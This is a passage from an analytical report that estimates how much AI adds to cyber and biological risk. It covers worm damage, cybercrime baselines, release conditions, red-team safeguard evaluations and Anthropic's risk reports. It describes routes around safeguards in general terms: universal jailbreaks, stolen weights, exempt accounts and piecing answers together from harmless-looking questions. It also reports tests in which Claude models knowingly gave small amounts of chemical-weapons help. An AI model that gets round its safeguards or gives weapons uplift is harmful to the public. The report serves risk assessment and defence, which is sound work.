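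They put WannaCry at $1 billion to $4 billion. The upper figure assumes that each of its 230,000 infections cost as much as one of NotPetya's, and the lower one scales up the cost to English hospitals. Taking $1 billion for WannaCry, the average for 2009 to 2025 is:

($1 billion + $10 billion) ÷ 17 years ≈ $0.65 billion a year

Halstead and Righetti round this to "on the order of $1 billion". Two worms in 17 years also imply a roughly one in eight chance of a major worm in any given year.

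WannaCry and NotPetya could both have done more harm, since a researcher halted WannaCry after about seven hours and NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. Simple extrapolations to a worst case range from $6 billion to almost $4 trillion. Halstead and Righetti distrust the highest results because defenders would react, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers fail. They give more weight to three scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's, which range from $85 billion to $193 billion. Because security has improved since 2017, they take about $150 billion as a rough upper limit on the damage from a worm today.

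### Who answered, and what they had to assume

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey. Of the 33 people invited, 13 superforecasters and eight experts replied in July and August 2025. Two of the experts answered only a shorter version. In a second wave that winter, 13 superforecasters and four experts replied. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

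Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the authors' own estimates. This avoided the anchoring problem in Righetti's review of his biological model, where reviewers saw his numbers first. But respondents could not discuss their answers, so some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the questions.

Respondents made forecasts for 2026 under two scenarios. In the baseline, AI does not improve further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to build tools as powerful as those behind WannaCry and NotPetya. Forecasts for the second scenario are conditional on AI having this ability, which most respondents did not expect in 2026. The median superforecaster expected it around 2030 and the median expert a year or two later.

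Those dates now look too late. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos greatly improved on earlier models at this kind of work. Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a similarly capable model would meet the condition if someone released it openly without safeguards.

### Building the risk from ability and willingness

Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk in two ways. One is a model with five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to leading states. For each class, the yearly chance of an attack is:

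chance it can build the tools × chance it can do the rest × chance that someone in it is willing

For leading states, the paper's own central values are 95%, 100% and 3%, which multiply to 2.9%. The next table repeats this calculation for the baseline, using the medians from the second wave and combining hobbyists with individual professionals.

| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
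|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hackers | 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal groups | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Leading states | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one attack in a year | 4.2% | 38% | 26% |

Multiplying medians by hand gives only a rough estimate, and the expert figures come from just four people. Still, the results show how much the groups disagree about which actors are dangerous. The median expert estimated a 35% chance that a leading state would be willing to release such a worm in a given year, while the authors' estimate was 3%. NotPetya is the only past example, so there is little historical evidence to go on.

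There was much less disagreement about individual hackers. With tens of thousands of professionals to choose from, all three groups thought it very likely that at least one would release a worm if able. Ability is therefore what holds the risk down, and AI could change it. Using the authors' other values, a 25% chance of building the tools would add:

25% × 8% × 85% = 1.7 percentage points a year

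The 8% is the chance that an individual professional could do the remaining work. An AI that can build the tools would probably help with the rest too. If it raised the 8% to a hypothetical 50%, the addition would be almost 11 points. The formula also treats each class as if all its members had the same ability, although thousands of people trying separately would have more chances to succeed. Halstead and Righetti now think a separate input for the number of attackers would have been better.

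The model converts the probabilities into expected damage using a figure of $1 billion to $150 billion per worm. The simulated increase in expected damage is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The 90% intervals for the underlying estimates span a factor of 10 to 100. The model covers only the first major attack, because that attack might lead to better defences or to imitators, and it leaves out any help AI might give defenders.

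### The direct estimates

The other method was to ask for the totals. The first-wave medians are below. The two baseline probabilities are calculated from the multiples that Halstead and Righetti report.

| Estimate for 2026 | Group | No further AI progress | With the assumed ability | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion | Experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
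| | Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

The baseline answers are not very consistent with each other. Assuming that a major worm costs $10 billion to $100 billion, Halstead and Righetti infer a baseline of $2.4 billion a year from the experts' probabilities (90% interval: $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million a year from the superforecasters' ($110 million to $7.8 billion). Both are close to the historical average. The respondents' own totals are about ten times that average, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible.

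The method of calculating those totals helps explain the gap. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the survey multiplied each probability by the damage and added up the results. The median superforecaster gave a 35% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion, which contributes at most $350 million. But the median answer for damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion was 0.1%, which contributes between $1 billion and $10 billion. Damage of $1 trillion would be a hundred times the cost of NotPetya and five times the worst Lloyd's scenario. Someone who answered 0.01% instead of 0.1% would have a much lower total, though few people can judge the difference between those probabilities.

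The multiples are safer to quote than the dollar amounts because they are similar across both groups and both questions. The added damage in dollars depends on the baseline. Multiplying the experts' baseline of $15 billion by about 4.5 adds $52 billion a year, while applying the same multiple to a historical baseline of $1 billion adds only $3.5 billion. Halstead and Righetti trust the lower baseline more, so they conclude that AI would add billions of dollars a year, even though the survey's totals are in the tens of billions.

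### Safeguards and early access

Halstead and Righetti also asked how two policies would change the chance of a $10 billion worm, compared with open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce it, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. The survey therefore provides no agreed figure for the remaining risk.

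Under one policy, companies provide access to their models only through their own services, train them to refuse dangerous requests, and fix weaknesses in the safeguards as people report them. A small team of testers fails to defeat the safeguards in a week, but a larger team succeeds within two months. Respondents thought this policy would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Many worried that a capable group would steal a model, remove its safeguards and sell the resulting tools to others. Some added that companies would struggle to tell criminals from legitimate security researchers.

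This policy also assumes that no freely downloadable model is meaningfully better than the best of August 2024. That is no longer realistic, because Halstead and Righetti estimate that open models are about six months behind the frontier. The forecast also assumes that every comparable model has the same safeguards, so a company cannot attribute the benefit to its own, as with the epidemic panel's mitigations.

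The other policy gives an unrestricted model to Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers, while the public gets a version with safeguards. After four months, anyone can download the unrestricted model. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough to find and fix the most serious flaws, and some thought the later open release would cancel much of the benefit.

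The remaining risk depends heavily on which of these views is right. A policy would have to cut the experts' 41% chance of a $10 billion worm by about 71% to return it to the 12% baseline. A 10% cut would leave it at 37%.

Four months of protection under the early-access policy would remove a third of the 29 points that AI adds, leaving a total risk of about 31%. This assumes that the risk is even throughout the year, that the guarded period removes all the risk AI adds, and that the head start has no lasting benefit. The total would be lower if defenders used the time well. Halstead and Righetti, however, expect the danger to be greatest in the first weeks and months after a release, because attackers can use a newly found flaw before people install the repair. They guess that 90% of users of common software install repairs within two weeks to three months.

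Even an agreed reduction would not give a figure for total damage after mitigations, because the policy question covered only the chance of a $10 billion worm. A safeguard might prevent many small attacks but do little against the largest, or the reverse.

### The baseline for all cybercrime

Worms are a small part of cybercrime, and many other estimates of AI's effect are percentage increases in the whole. Converting those into dollars requires a figure for what cybercrime costs already. The $500 billion estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues, with its 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, has three parts:

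| Part of the cost | Source | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from individuals | American survey of victims | $200 billion |
| Business losses and the cost of responding | British government survey | $200 billion |
| Other spending on defence | Global security spending | $100 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion |

The three sources are independent but measure different things, so one can't be used to check another. An error in any of them carries over into the total. The estimate also scales up surveys from two rich countries by the size of other economies, which adds uncertainty because crime and defences differ between countries.

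The figure includes online fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud. It leaves out lost production, damaged reputations and stolen intellectual property, which are harder to measure.

The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, according to DeXpose's *Cybercrime Statistics 2026 (Updated)*, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. Much of the gap arises because the FBI figure is for the United States, which has roughly a quarter of the world economy. Scaling it up to the whole world gives about $66 billion. The rest of the gap comes from crimes that victims never report and costs that the FBI mostly does not count, such as repairs and defence.

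Other estimates are higher. UNICRI's *Tracking the unseen* (2026) cites Global Anti-Scam Alliance research suggesting that scammers alone stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. Replacing the $200 billion for individuals with this figure would raise the total to about $740 billion, still within the interval. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) reports a much-quoted prediction by the firm Cybersecurity Ventures of $10.5 trillion for 2025, ten times the interval's upper end. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that security vendors have a commercial interest in large figures.

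### What the same percentage is worth

The choice among these baselines can matter more than the estimate of AI's effect.

| Baseline | Yearly cost | A 2% rise adds | A 20% rise adds | Rise needed to add $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the FBI, 2024 | $16.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $3.3 billion | about 600% |
| Low end of the interval | $100 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion | 100% |
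| Central estimate | $500 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | 20% |
| High end of the interval | $1 trillion | $20 billion | $200 billion | 10% |
| Cybersecurity Ventures, 2025 | $10.5 trillion | $210 billion | $2.1 trillion | about 1% |

OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage. On the central estimate, AI would cause that much if it raised losses from existing crime by 20%, which Lukosiute and colleagues think could happen through greater efficiency alone. On the FBI's figure, losses would have to rise sevenfold. Reaching California's threshold of $1 billion would take a rise of 0.2% on the central estimate and 6% on the FBI's. However, company safety policies usually concern single disasters, so a developer might not count damage that builds up through millions of small frauds.

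A worm's estimated cost and the $500 billion also include different losses, so the first cannot simply be divided by the second. In the mildest Lloyd's scenario, a worm costs $85 billion, but only about $9 billion of that goes to repairs and ransoms. The rest is lost production and sales, which Lukosiute and colleagues exclude from their $500 billion total. The worm would therefore add less than 2% to that total, although its full cost equals 17% of it.

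## Converting safeguards and access limits into a number

The worm survey gave no agreed figure for the risk that would remain with safeguards in place. Anterola and colleagues obtain such a figure by multiplication. They estimate how much harm a model would add each year if anyone could use it through a company's public service, and then adjust that total for other ways of releasing the model:

added harm under a release condition = exposure factor × added harm with public access

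The exposure factor is 1 for public access. It is lower if the company vets its users or keeps the model for its own staff, and it can be above 1 if anyone can download the weights. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the results range from about $136 billion a year with open weights to almost nothing when use is internal only. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, and they advise against using the figures for release decisions without independent validation.

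### Added harm with public access

The calculation starts from the $500 billion a year that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for all cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues treat this as harm without AI, although the surveys behind it are recent enough to include some crimes committed with AI. They divide it among ten kinds of attack and five levels of attacker, from amateurs (level 1) to states (level 5). For each kind, they estimate how many extra attempts AI would cause and how many of those would succeed. For phishing, the steps are:

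extra attempts = 20% × 80 million = 16 million

extra successes = 12% × 16 million = 1.92 million

added harm = 1.92 million × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

| Level and kind of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Success rate without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Loss per success | Added loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 10% | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
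| 1: Basic malware | 20 million | 10% | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| 2: Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| 2: Ransomware, small firms | 500,000 | 20% | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| 3: Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| 3: Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 50% | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
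| 4: Attacks through unknown software flaws | 2,500 | 20% | 5% | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| 4: Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10% | 5% | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| 5: Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |
| 5: National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | under $0.01 billion |
| Total | | | | | | $67.9 billion |

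Anterola and colleagues expect few of the extra attempts at levels 4 and 5 to succeed, because they think AI would attract less skilled people.

Some of these inputs conflict with other evidence. The two ransomware rows imply losses of $155 billion a year before any increase from AI. Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments for 2024, and ransoms make up about a fifth of the losses in SaferAI's ransomware model. Combining those figures gives an estimate of about $4 billion in worldwide ransomware losses, almost 40 times less.

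The total also leaves out any help AI gives to attacks that would have happened anyway. If the existing attempts at levels 1 to 3 succeeded as often as the extra ones, phishing losses alone would rise by another $16 billion. The same change in all six rows would bring the total to about $164 billion.

Only the two rows for large firms depend on a test of the AI model. Their 60% success rate comes from a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. In an earlier evaluation, three of ten attempts succeeded. Anterola and colleagues also calculate a rate of 8.4% by multiplying success rates for the separate stages of such an attack, most of them taken from SaferAI's work on small firms. They use the 60% figure without resolving the sevenfold difference.

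If the model never completed the test, the total would still be $49.9 billion. The dollar estimate is therefore little help in deciding which capability should trigger safeguards, because even a model that always fails would far exceed $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues instead propose triggering safeguards once a model's completion rate on the test is distinguishable from zero.

### Results for each release condition

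Anterola and colleagues build the exposure factor from five parts:

exposure = access × capability kept × speed × chance of escaping detection + leakage

"Access" is the share of attackers who can get in, and "leakage" covers theft and other routes around the controls. Suppose vetting lets in 5% of attackers, who keep 80% of the model's abilities, work at half speed and escape detection 40% of the time. Multiplying these gives 0.8%, and adding leakage of 0.5% gives an exposure of 1.3%. Better vetting or monitoring could not reduce exposure below the 0.5% from leakage.

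The published factors differ by level of attacker.

| Release condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Added loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
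| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues estimate that safety filters remove about 42% of the added harm and that vetting removes more than 99%, but they cite no source for any of the factors they use. For vetted access, they assume that nearly all state attackers could pose as legitimate customers, yet they set the factor for states at 0.09, meaning that 9% of the added harm from states remains. The other parts of the formula must therefore remove about nine-tenths of the harm from states that get in.

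Small changes to these guesses can reverse the conclusion about vetted access. If the factor for level 3 were 0.05 instead of 0.009, the added loss would rise from $0.32 billion to $1.05 billion.

Access to Mythos Preview has already leaked. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The group reportedly kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor (Fortune, 2026). One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to doubt very small factors that nobody has measured.

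### The exposure allowed under $1 billion

The calculation can also run backwards, from an acceptable level of harm to the exposure that would produce it:

largest exposure for $1 billion a year = $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5%

largest exposure for $500 million a year = $500 million ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.74%

Anterola and colleagues present these percentages as targets for auditors. To show it had met a target, a developer would need data on how often its identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users defeat its safeguards and monitoring, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts, and how well it protects its model weights. Much of this information may not be public.

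The next table shows how the target changes with other inputs. The last row uses the calculation above for existing attacks, and the other results come from Anterola and colleagues.

| Assumption | Added loss with public access | Largest exposure for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, not $500 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
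| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |
| The model never completes the network test | $49.9 billion | 2.0% |
| Defenders' AI prevents half the added harm at levels 1 and 2 | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
| Defenders' AI prevents all the added harm at levels 1 and 2 | $18.25 billion | 5.5% |
| Existing attacks at levels 1 to 3 also succeed more often | $164 billion | 0.6% |

The estimated harm with public access is far above $1 billion in every row, while with vetted access it ranges from $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion across the three baselines. But these tests vary the harm with public access and not the exposure factors, so they provide little reassurance about vetting.

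### Comparing a yearly total with California's threshold

The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's SB-53, which counts only property damage or loss from a single incident towards that figure (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anterola and colleagues compare this threshold with a yearly total spread over millions of crimes. They acknowledge the difference and use $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

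An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from 50,000 thefts of $20,000 each, all far below the legal threshold, or from a 10% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster, which is much closer to what the law describes.

In the table of attacks, only the two kinds at level 5 have an average loss above $1 billion. Multiplying their extra attempts by their success rates gives 0.0026 extra successes a year, or roughly one every 380 years, even with public access. This is probably too low, because some attacks through suppliers would cost more than their $500 million average. The model gives 0.35 extra successful supplier attacks a year. If one in ten cost over $1 billion, the chance of at least one that large would be about 3.5% a year. Anterola and colleagues give no distribution of losses, so the actual probability cannot be calculated from their model.

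The baseline for the largest attacks is also doubtful. It implies six successful disruptions of critical infrastructure a year at $3 billion each, plus at least one national-scale compromise costing $10 billion. NotPetya is the only worm since 2009 to have cost about $10 billion.

The law is also narrower because its provision on cyberattacks covers only a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who asks a chatbot to write phishing messages and then sends them himself seems to fall outside it. Much of the $49.65 billion at levels 1 and 2 may be harm of this kind, so a developer cannot use the $67.9 billion to show whether its model creates a catastrophic risk under SB-53.

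### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues use the same basic formula for biology, with casualties in place of dollars, but put no numbers into it. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and conclude that too little evidence exists to estimate AI's effect on the whole chain. They identify these gaps:

- No test covers the whole chain, still leaves room for models to improve, and has validation from several companies.
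- No published panel has estimated AI's effect on each stage against an explicit baseline, using a method that several companies accept.
- The available tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. None directly measures whether AI would help with delivering a weapon.
- Experts disagree about how often an attacker who fails at one stage could take another route, and about how far skill at one stage carries over to the next.
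- There are almost no past attacks against which to check an estimate.

The lack of tests for practical stages matters because AI can't help attackers much with a stage they already pass easily. If they pass planning 80% of the time, even perfect advice would raise their chance of completing the whole chain by only a quarter. If they pass a stage 5% of the time, help with that stage could raise the chance up to twentyfold.

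Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the full chain, but other groups cannot repeat them. According to Anterola and colleagues, participants scored 1.82 times as high with one model as without AI, and 1.97 times as high with a later model. Anthropic then judged the next model slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences could be due to chance.

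Righetti faced similar gaps and filled them with interviews and his own judgement. Anterola and colleagues want a threshold that outside auditors can check, which requires stronger evidence. Their proposed threshold would apply if a simulation showed, for example, a doubling of the chance of success at the 90th percentile, driven by the practical stages. Nobody yet has the estimates needed to run that simulation. The epidemic panel's 0.4% cannot be used for this because it does not separate the stages.

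A casualty estimate would also raise a problem of scale, because California's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, whereas Anterola and colleagues model attacks with mass casualties. A developer could stay below a limit designed for those attacks and still exceed California's.

### Measuring safeguards by the time they cost an attacker

To calculate how much risk safeguards remove, a developer needs test results both with and without them. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, most AI companies report only one of the two. Even complete results do not show how much protection is enough for a given level of risk, a problem the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discusses in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

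AISI researchers helped develop one possible way to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how an imaginary developer could use it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the developer measures how much time its safeguards add to an attacker's work.

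Experts write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would want. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to those requests. The developer records how long each member takes and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as an answer from the model without safeguards).

Banning testers would interrupt this work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes three days, and a tester would have lost four accounts while obtaining ten answers, the developer adds 12 days to the tester's time.

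The imaginary developer also updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered ways around them. During the test, it updates them after every three successful requests if that comes sooner. Without this extra rule, a tester could use one method to get through the whole set of requests in a day, whereas a real attacker would have to stop and act on the answers.

Clymer and colleagues combine the results with estimates of how long attackers persist:

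yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the harm per success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. Safeguards delay progress, so a person who would have reached a 10% chance after three months needs those three months plus the time spent getting past the safeguards. Subtracting the risk in a world without the assistant gives the remaining added risk. The paper's equation for that world uses the unguarded model's success curve, which is apparently a mistake, because the paper defines a separate curve for the world without the assistant.

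The invented example below assumes that safeguards take up half of an attacker's time.

| How long attackers persist | Share of attackers | Success without the AI | With the unguarded AI | With the guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 12 months | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Average | | 1.3% | 8.2% | 3.5% |

With 100 attempts a year and $10 million of harm per success, expected annual harm is $13 million without the AI, $82 million with the AI but no safeguards, and $35 million with the AI and safeguards. Safeguards cut the harm added by the AI from $69 million to $22 million, or by 68%.

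The reduction depends on whether attackers have to get round the safeguards once or repeatedly. Suppose they need a month to find a method that then always works. Those who persist for only a month get no help from the AI, but those who persist for a year get 11 months of unrestricted help. If the chance of success is 6% after two months of such help and 37% after 11, the average chance is 5.5%, and $42 million of added harm remains. Frequent updates to the safeguards are valuable because they force attackers to find a new way round them.

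The safety case must also allow for safeguards that fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulate a method that suddenly appears and defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit, because attackers still have work to do. The developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month of noticing that risk is rising, which leaves up to two months to notice. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month period arbitrarily and accept that it would be too long if an attacker could do serious harm within days. The approach therefore suits slow projects better than fast cyberattacks.

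Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it is not an estimate of any real product's risk. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, so a developer that accepted Righetti's doubling of attempts among less trained people would have to raise *a* in the scenario with AI.

### Determined attackers and other models

Both methods can mislead if the attackers who get through differ from the rest. If safeguards stop 990 of 1,000 attackers, but the remaining ten would have caused 40% of the harm, the exposure factor should be 40%, even though only 1% of attackers got through. Anterola and colleagues partly address this by using different factors for different levels, but all attackers within a level still share one factor.

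Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If each attempt to get round a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, so a bypass rate per request, such as the one Anthropic publishes, cannot serve as an exposure factor. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by measuring the total time spent. But their example covers only novices with less than $30,000, so a well-funded criminal group would need a separate estimate.

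The protection also varies with the type of request. For Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, Anthropic lists which cyber harms the filters are designed to block and which they are not. An average across both groups could make the model look reasonably safe for uses that its filters don't cover. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores when one danger may involve several interacting scenarios.

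An attacker may also switch to another AI system. With Anterola and colleagues' inputs, a publicly accessible model that never completes the network test would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm. If criminals who cannot use Mythos Preview turned to an older model of that kind, keeping Mythos from everyone would prevent at most $18 billion of the $67.9 billion in added harm, leaving at least 73%. Halstead and Righetti estimate that open models are about six months behind the frontier, so such a substitute is likely to exist.

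Clymer and colleagues measure the added risk against a world in which the developer has not released its assistant. If attackers there could use an equally capable model from a rival, the assistant would appear to add almost nothing. The rival could calculate the same result for its own model, even though attackers would have far less help if neither model were available.

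## Reading what AI developers say about their remaining risk

Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by judging its risk in two ways. Marginal risk is what its models add to the risk from other companies' models. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would pose if every company had models and practices like Anthropic's. The *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated Anthropic's contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" by both measures.

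The report gives no probability for this verdict. It includes some measurements, such as how much a model improved people's attack plans, but converting them into a yearly risk requires further assumptions. The risk levels that OpenAI and Google DeepMind assign describe what a model could do without safeguards, so they are not estimates of remaining risk.

### Two measures of one company's risk

In the invented example below, two companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker needs help from only one of them. The yearly risk of some disaster is 0.2% without AI, 0.3% if both models have good safeguards, and 1% if either has none.

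| Company A | Company B | Actual risk | A's marginal risk | A's absolute risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Safeguards | 0.3% | 0 | 0.1 points |
| Safeguards | None | 1% | 0 | 0.1 points |
| None | None | 1% | 0 | 0.8 points |
| None | Safeguards | 1% | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |

If neither company has safeguards, A's marginal risk is zero because attackers could use B's model instead. A's absolute risk of 0.8 points is a fairer measure of its practices. But if only A has safeguards, its marginal and absolute risk are both low while the actual risk is 1%. Anthropic could therefore be right about its own risk by both measures even if AI as a whole poses a much larger risk.

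### What "very low" covers

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It covers California's legal definition of the term in separate documents. Its verdict on catastrophic risk therefore doesn't show whether its models might contribute to an attack that killed 60 people, which would exceed California's threshold.

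Anthropic's reasons for the rating also differ by model. It considers the risk from older and smaller models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, to be low because they could not help an attacker much even without safeguards. But models in the class of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February, may be able to give significant help to people with a basic technical education, so their low rating depends on safeguards. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous biological content.

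The classifiers matter because a model's own refusals are unreliable. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes tests in which Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were easier to misuse in some settings where they operated a computer, and sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons.

### The uplift trial

To measure how much Claude could help without safeguards, Anthropic gave people two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude with no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Scores marked "about" are calculated from the published multiples.

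| Group | Average score | Multiple of control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 38% | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 |
| Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards | about 70% | 2.8 |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but not clearly. Its range is 50% to 76%, or 2.0 to 3.0 times the control group's score, without accounting for uncertainty in the control group's score. Anthropic still gave Opus 4 the stronger safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed them.

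A threshold stated as a multiple also depends on how well the control group does. If better websites raised that group's score from 25% to 40%, a perfect plan would score only 2.5 times as high, so no model could reach a multiple of 2.8.

The trial measured the quality of plans, and every participant who used Opus 4 still made critical errors. If any one of those errors would have stopped a real attack, the chance of success may not have changed despite the multiple of 2.53. As with the RAND scores, plan quality cannot be converted directly into a probability of success.

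Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6. It applies its stronger safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserves these expensive trials for weaker models that may not need those safeguards. This is a reasonable way to decide which models to protect, but it means the 2.53 figure describes a model from May 2025. Newer Anthropic models scored 0.89 and 0.91 on two sets of virology tasks, above the company's threshold of 0.8.

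Anthropic writes that it is hard to infer from such test results how much Claude would help with a real project lasting months. Anthropic doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and the tests have to use safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

### One day in five to ten

The February report also repeats a May 2025 forecast about jailbreaks. Anthropic was most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all dangerous questions in a field, because it thought a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly known on at most one day in every 5 to 10. "Publicly known" means that someone could find the method with an internet search.

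Suppose unrestricted help from Claude would add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster. If attackers benefited in proportion to the number of days a jailbreak was available, safeguards would reduce the added risk to 0.1–0.2 points. But the added risk also depends on the pattern of those days.

One day in ten could mean 36 separate days a year or a single period of 36 days. An attacker who needed help for 30 days in a row could get it only during the single period. An attacker who needed only one long conversation would do better with separate days, because they would never have to wait long for the next one.

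Anthropic expects sustained help to be far more useful to an attacker than a single conversation, though it says it can't be confident about this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained help probably raises the risk more. But he thinks an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems, in which case one conversation could also make a large difference.

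Estimating yearly risk would also require the other inputs to Clymer and colleagues' safety case, such as the number of attackers and how much a jailbreak degrades the model's answers. Anthropic has not published values for these inputs.

The forecast also covers only one way of getting help. Anthropic lists several others, which it considers less likely:

- finding a jailbreak privately, or buying one
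- misusing the account of a customer whom Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers
- stealing the model's weights
- piecing together an answer from harmless-looking questions

It redacted one further route entirely. In February, one life sciences company could already have up to 10,000 exempt users, a few hundred people elsewhere had exemptions, and a version for government users with security clearances did not require the classifiers.

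The forecast itself proved accurate. As of February, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it introduced the classifiers in May 2025. Its paid testers and outside red teams had found some privately, and fixing those took longer than Anthropic had hoped.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

The most serious known failure came from a setting, not a jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report, in August, that the classifiers had never run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges there from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting, which was meant for internal use, had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

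In February, Anthropic had written that it expected periods with the classifiers down to be rare, and that it would regard any such period as somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak available. By then, the contractors had had unfiltered access every day for about nine months, so the figure of one day in 5 to 10 did not apply to them.

The risk this created depends on who the contractors were. Righetti assumes that, with capable AI, about 0.06 per million science graduates would attempt a biological attack in a given year. If the contractors resembled science graduates in general, the chance that any of the 50,000 would try in a year was about 0.3%. That calculation fails if an attacker took the job to get access. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly, and Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have been hired before April 2026.

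To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The results, as The Next Web gives them, were:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
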